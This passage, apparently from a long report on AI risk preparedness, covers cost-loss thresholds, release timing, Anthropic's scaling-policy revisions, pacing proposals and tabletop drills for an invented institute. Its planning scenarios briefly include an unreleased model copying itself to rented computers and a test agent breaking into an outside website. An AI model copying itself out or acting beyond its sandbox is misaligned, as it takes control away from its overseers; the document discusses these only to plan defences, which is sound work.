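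A safety team inside an AI developer can test unreleased models, and it knows when executives will decide on a release and what worries them. But the company wants to release the model, and the team's members may own shares. The team should therefore record its estimate before the release meeting, and someone outside the product's chain of command should set its leader's pay. The team also needs a route to the board. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to give employees who manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. A developer would also need a faster route, because monthly updates would be too slow for a model due out next week.

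Outside evaluators are freer to disagree, but they often rely on developers for access and permission to publish. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review, but another developer might, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its conclusions without being asked. Before testing begins, the evaluator should secure the right to publish at least its overall judgment, and agree with the developer on which government institute it may tell about an urgent danger.

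An evaluator also needs to know whom to warn and by when. OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal sat in a public inbox for about 36 hours, and a model could easily be released during a similar delay. The evaluator should ask for the date of the release decision and the name of an executive with the authority to postpone it. It may have to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but withholding all the evidence would invite the kind of doubt American officials faced in Paris and Berlin. If the evaluator let one of the developer's engineers inspect a few of the most worrying test runs, the developer could check the claim itself.

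## Deciding in advance what a warning triggers

Wexcombe's director has until 19 March to decide whether a 37% chance is high enough to lend the maintainers two testers for a month. If nobody has set a threshold, the decision may depend on how busy the director is that week. Staff could have worked out a better answer in January by comparing the resources each response would take with the loss it would avoid.

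### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the feared event happened. If the event has probability p, the precaution saves p × L on average. It is therefore worth taking when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule.

Lending the testers would cost Wexcombe $200,000, including contractors to support them and the income lost by delaying the institute's own tests. The worst flaws would be fixed sooner, avoiding an estimated $1 million in damage if the open-weight model arrived. The director could also reorganize the institute so that most staff helped maintainers for the rest of the year, which would cost $600,000 and avoid a further $1 million in damage. As before, the numbers are invented.

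| Response | Cost | Average saving at 37% | Worth it above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend two testers | $200,000 | $370,000 | 20% | Yes |
| Reorganize the institute | $600,000 | $370,000 | 60% | Not yet |

In January the director chose 40% as the threshold for moving staff, without working out what the move would cost. The calculation replaces that guess. It also makes the exact forecast less important, because the staff's range, from 23% to 54%, lies between the two calculated thresholds. But if the open-weight model had failed all ten new tasks, the forecast would have fallen to about 17%, and neither response would have been worth its cost.

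A director who follows this rule will often seem to have wasted money. In 100 decisions like this one, Wexcombe would spend $20 million on precautions and avoid $37 million in losses, but 63 of the precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If two testers could prevent just half of the $1 million in damage, the threshold would double to 40% and the director should say no. Staff should therefore check how well a response would work as carefully as they check the forecast.

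The threshold also depends on whose losses the organization counts. Most of the damage would fall on people who use the software, and Wexcombe counts it because it exists to protect them. A developer that delays a model bears much of the loss itself, while much of the harm from releasing a dangerous model would fall on others. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, it would set its threshold ten times too high. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in setting developers' thresholds.

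The rule is less helpful for catastrophes, because almost any precaution passes when L is enormous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, warns that people can use this reasoning to defend almost any spending on safety. Preparing too much also does harm, such as by creating rules that only large companies can afford to follow and by keeping some research from being started. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and appear late. An organization with a fixed budget should therefore compare its possible precautions and fund the ones that avoid the most loss per dollar.

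### Whether there is time to respond

A response that is worth its cost can still come too late. It works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time remaining.

Wexcombe tests new models within three days, and maintainers need about eight weeks to fix the flaws. How long the decision takes depends on whether the director answers each warning within a week or saves it for a quarterly meeting.

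| Days needed | Answer within a week | Quarterly meeting, average wait | Quarterly meeting, longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Carry out | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 66 | 104 | 149 |

If the dangerous model came out 95 days after the first evidence and a director answered within a week, the work would finish 29 days before the release. With an average wait for a quarterly meeting instead, it would finish nine days after the release.

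AI developers now release models much too quickly to review at quarterly meetings. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon, released in November, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, one developer would release about seven models between quarterly meetings. Most would not need their own meeting. Neon, for example, scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index. Wexcombe should test every important release, but call a meeting only when a result moves a forecast past one of its thresholds.

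Noticing a risk can also take too long. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to help judge the biological risks of its models. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

The time condition can conflict with the cost-loss rule. Reorganizing Wexcombe is worthwhile only if the forecast is above 60%, but by the time it gets that high, there may be too few weeks left to reorganize. The director can reduce this problem by starting the slow parts now, such as drafting contracts and asking funders whether Wexcombe may spend their grants differently. If $10,000 of preparation would make the reorganization three weeks faster, it may well be worth the money even when the forecast is 37%.

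Governments could decide faster in a similar way. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency proposes a weekly council of officials and AI developers. The council would send its assessment to one senior White House official, who could order tests or convene an emergency response.

### If-then commitments and their critics

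An if-then commitment states what an organization will do if an AI model reaches a particular level of ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that such a commitment settles who will act, and how, without anyone having to predict when a model will reach that level. Deciding early also matters because once a developer has a finished model that crosses the threshold, people who want to release it have a strong motive to argue that the threshold was wrong. The American government had no such commitment when Mythos Preview appeared, and spent nearly three months changing its mind.

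The RAND review advises against committing to specific responses in advance, and recommends using indicators to structure people's judgment instead. One reason is that no single milestone has changed policy dramatically, even though AI systems have passed professional examinations and gained users very quickly. Another is that the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

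The history is weaker evidence against if-then commitments than it first appears. Governments had mostly not committed in advance to a response to those milestones, so the history doesn't show whether officials would have kept such a commitment. But, as the review argues, a response chosen a year ahead may not suit the event.

The same review recommends explicit triggers for reassessing a plan. For example, it says planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. It also suggests matching the evidence to the decision. A government should respond to a dangerous ability when someone demonstrates it, before the model goes on sale, but it can base help for displaced workers on what happens to jobs and wages if it has already built the programs.

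Wexcombe can combine the two approaches, depending on how disruptive the response would be. Lending two testers disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so it could start automatically when a forecast passes 20%, unless the director objects in writing within two working days. If the forecast passes 60%, the director and the board would have to meet within a week, decide whether to reorganize, and record their decision. They could still use their judgment, but nobody could postpone the question until November.

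### How Anthropic applied and revised its thresholds

Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The main success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its next level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these filters and that the cost was reasonable. In some cases it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it introduced the safeguards as a precaution. But the uncertainty left the company with a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act too.

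Anthropic also revised the policy as its models approached the thresholds. Its log of changes shows that in May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

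The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this commitment because it might fall behind competitors that had not made the same one. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but for future ones it now publishes nonbinding goals and grades its own progress.

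Anthropic continued to revise its policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July. One clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Another reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

A company that can change a threshold whenever a model comes near it has made a weak commitment, although some of these revisions probably improved the policy, and a threshold that nobody may correct would soon be useless. Anthropic's thresholds worked best when it could adopt the safeguards on its own and treated doubt as a reason to act, and worst when the response would have meant losing its market position.

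Wexcombe can protect its own triggers with two rules. If staff can't tell whether a forecast has passed a threshold, they act as if it has. Anyone may propose a change to a trigger, but a change that makes a response less likely takes effect only after three months, so that nobody can use it to avoid a pending decision.

### Two alternatives to relying on single thresholds

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from August 2026, recommends preparing responses that would be useful in many different crises. Its method starts with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each, planners write eight scenarios, one for each combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. This keeps them from writing the same scenario over and over. By contrast, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government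 once used for emergency planning were about terrorism.

For each possible response, planners then ask whether it would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it would do. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Planners can work out who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal power could shut the computers down, without estimating how likely the scenario is.

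In a pilot, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every way of setting priorities except one. That one counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, and it favored containing a model already in use. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 responses, each at most twice, so its ranking is only illustrative. The method also needs triggers, because planners are meant to repeat it when conditions pass agreed signposts.

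Wexcombe could do a small version in an afternoon, using the four ways its January plan might fail.

| Preparation | Open-weight models catch up | Thieves post a restricted model | Maintainers fall behind | The benchmark stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two testers who can change tasks within a day | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Up-to-date emergency contacts for maintainers | Helps | Helps | Helps | No |
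| Computing power on call | Helps | Helps | No | Helps |
| Legal advice on handling stolen models | No | Helps | No | No |

The testers and contacts should come first, even if nobody agrees on the forecasts.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system modeled on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In one of its two layers, developers and outside researchers report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to specialists who have already planned a response, such as isolating a network or revoking access to a model. The coordinator can also spot patterns that no single developer would see, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models.

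The other layer requires more safeguards as measured risk rises, much as banks with riskier loans must hold more capital. One of its three measures is

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. If a developer connects a model to more of its systems and its reach rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the compute at risk becomes five times as large, although the model is the same. Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access counts as much as five hours through the public interface. The last measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

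Recent trends in these measures would set the basic level of safeguards, and a dangerous test result could tighten them immediately. Mehta prefers this combination to a single threshold because developers might hide progress near a threshold or plan releases to stay just below it. Developers could still manipulate the measures, as banks have done with their own risk calculations, so the proposal includes standard scoring rules and outside audits.

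Mehta admits that the comparison with banking has limits. Central banks can lend money in a financial crisis, but nothing similar could rescue the world from an AI system that had escaped control. Nobody has calibrated the measures, and the American agencies he suggests have no power to require the reports. His proposal could therefore look rigorous while giving false assurance. Its most useful idea for a small organization is to respond in steps, as Wexcombe does at 20% and 60%.

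### Buying time

An organization can also try to delay the event instead of responding faster. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says society may need "the option to buy time" and asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

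On 30 November, Amodei announced two steps. First, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. Second, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would limit the speed of such research at every developer.

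*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these steps would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Step | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
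| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days, for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all developers, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days, for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay probably gains so little time because the company's other research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, but Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates, but Anthropic has only promised an experiment. All the figures come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight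 underestimate.

Even if that estimate is right, the delay may have been worthwhile. Although it gives the rest of the world only a few more days, Anthropic's security staff get at least six more weeks before they have to protect the new model. The value of the delay depends on what they finish by January. Anyone who delays a project should therefore list the work that must be complete before it restarts, and name someone who can say if that work is incomplete.

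Outsiders can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. After earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Critics also consider a 14-day delay hopelessly short, as in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

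Wexcombe can't slow any developer down, but it can save an average of 38 days by answering warnings within a week instead of waiting for a quarterly meeting. The 14-day wait might postpone superintelligence by about as long.

### Testing the arrangements

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented emergency while an organizer gives them information in stages. Mehta suggests measuring how long people take to sort and pass on a report, how many of the planned measures they carry out, how long an intruder stays in the system, and how good the public disclosure is. His system has not yet been through such exercises, so there are no results showing how much they help.

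Wexcombe's first exercise might begin at 9 a.m. with a message that someone has posted a restricted model's weights online. At 9:30 the director becomes unreachable. At 10 a journalist calls, and at 11 a maintainer asks which flaws to fix first. The organizer records when somebody takes charge, when the first maintainer hears the news and whether the phone numbers work. Staff should leave with a short list of changes to make, each with an owner and a deadline, and repeat the failed parts of the exercise a month later.

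People behave differently when they know they are in an exercise, so Wexcombe also needs to test how staff respond on an ordinary day. Every two months, a board member and one tester could plant a false result in the log, such as an unknown open-weight model solving 25 of the 40 tasks. They would time how long the result takes to reach the director and stop the test before anyone contacts a maintainer. If the result never reaches the director, they can trace the step where it was lost.

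These tests could lead staff to dismiss a real signal as a planted one, much as Israeli officers dismissed preparations for an attack as an exercise. Staff should know that tests happen, and must pass on every signal as if it were real. The board member confirms whether a signal was planted only after staff have passed it on. As with Anthropic's search for break-ins, a perfect record would prove little. An organization that loses one signal in five would still pass on all six planted signals in a year about 26% of the time.

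The institute also needs a log of real warnings. Its first year might include these entries.

| Event | Result | Lead time | Time the response needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned on 12 March of a capable open-weight model by 31 July; none appeared | False alarm, at 37% | None | 63 days |
| Warned on 1 June that maintainers were falling behind; most of the flaws were still open on 31 July | Hit | 60 days | 30 days |
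| Warned on 3 September that a model would soon solve nearly every task; one did on 10 September | Hit, but too late | 7 days | 40 days |
| A test agent got into an outside website in October; nobody had warned of the risk | Miss | None | 1 day |

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event. The September forecast was correct, but it gave Wexcombe seven days to build a harder benchmark when it needed 40, so for planning purposes the warning failed. A log that counted only hits and false alarms would record the forecast as a hit.

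The monthly review of forecast questions should also look for missed warnings, because people don't file reports about warnings they didn't give. Someone who doesn't give warnings should lead it. The log should also record what each response cost and what it seems to have prevented. After a few years, the director would have better figures for C and L than the guesses made in the first January.

### A calendar for normal times and for a fast shift

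Wexcombe moves to a faster schedule if a forecast rises by 15 percentage points in a week, if two indicators appear in the same month, or if a developer privately reports a dangerous new ability. The director or either of two deputies can make the change. Wexcombe's thirty people can't keep this up for long, so the faster schedule ends after four weeks unless the director renews it.

| Task | Normal times | Fast capability shift |
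|---|---|---|
| Test important new models | Within three days | First results the same day |
| Read agents' logs and new papers | Every week | Every day |
| Call maintainers | Every month | Every week |
| Update indicators and forecasts | Every month | Every Monday, and after any major result |
| Answer a warning | Within a week | Within one working day |
| Hear from the two outsiders | Every quarter | Written objections within two days of a major proposal |
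| Check costs, losses and thresholds | Every quarter | Update costs and losses every two weeks; make no threshold harder to reach |
| Plant a false signal | Every two months | Stop |
| Hold a tabletop exercise | April and October | Postpone, and review the real response afterwards |
| List assumptions and score forecasts | January and July | Recheck the plan's assumptions in the first week |
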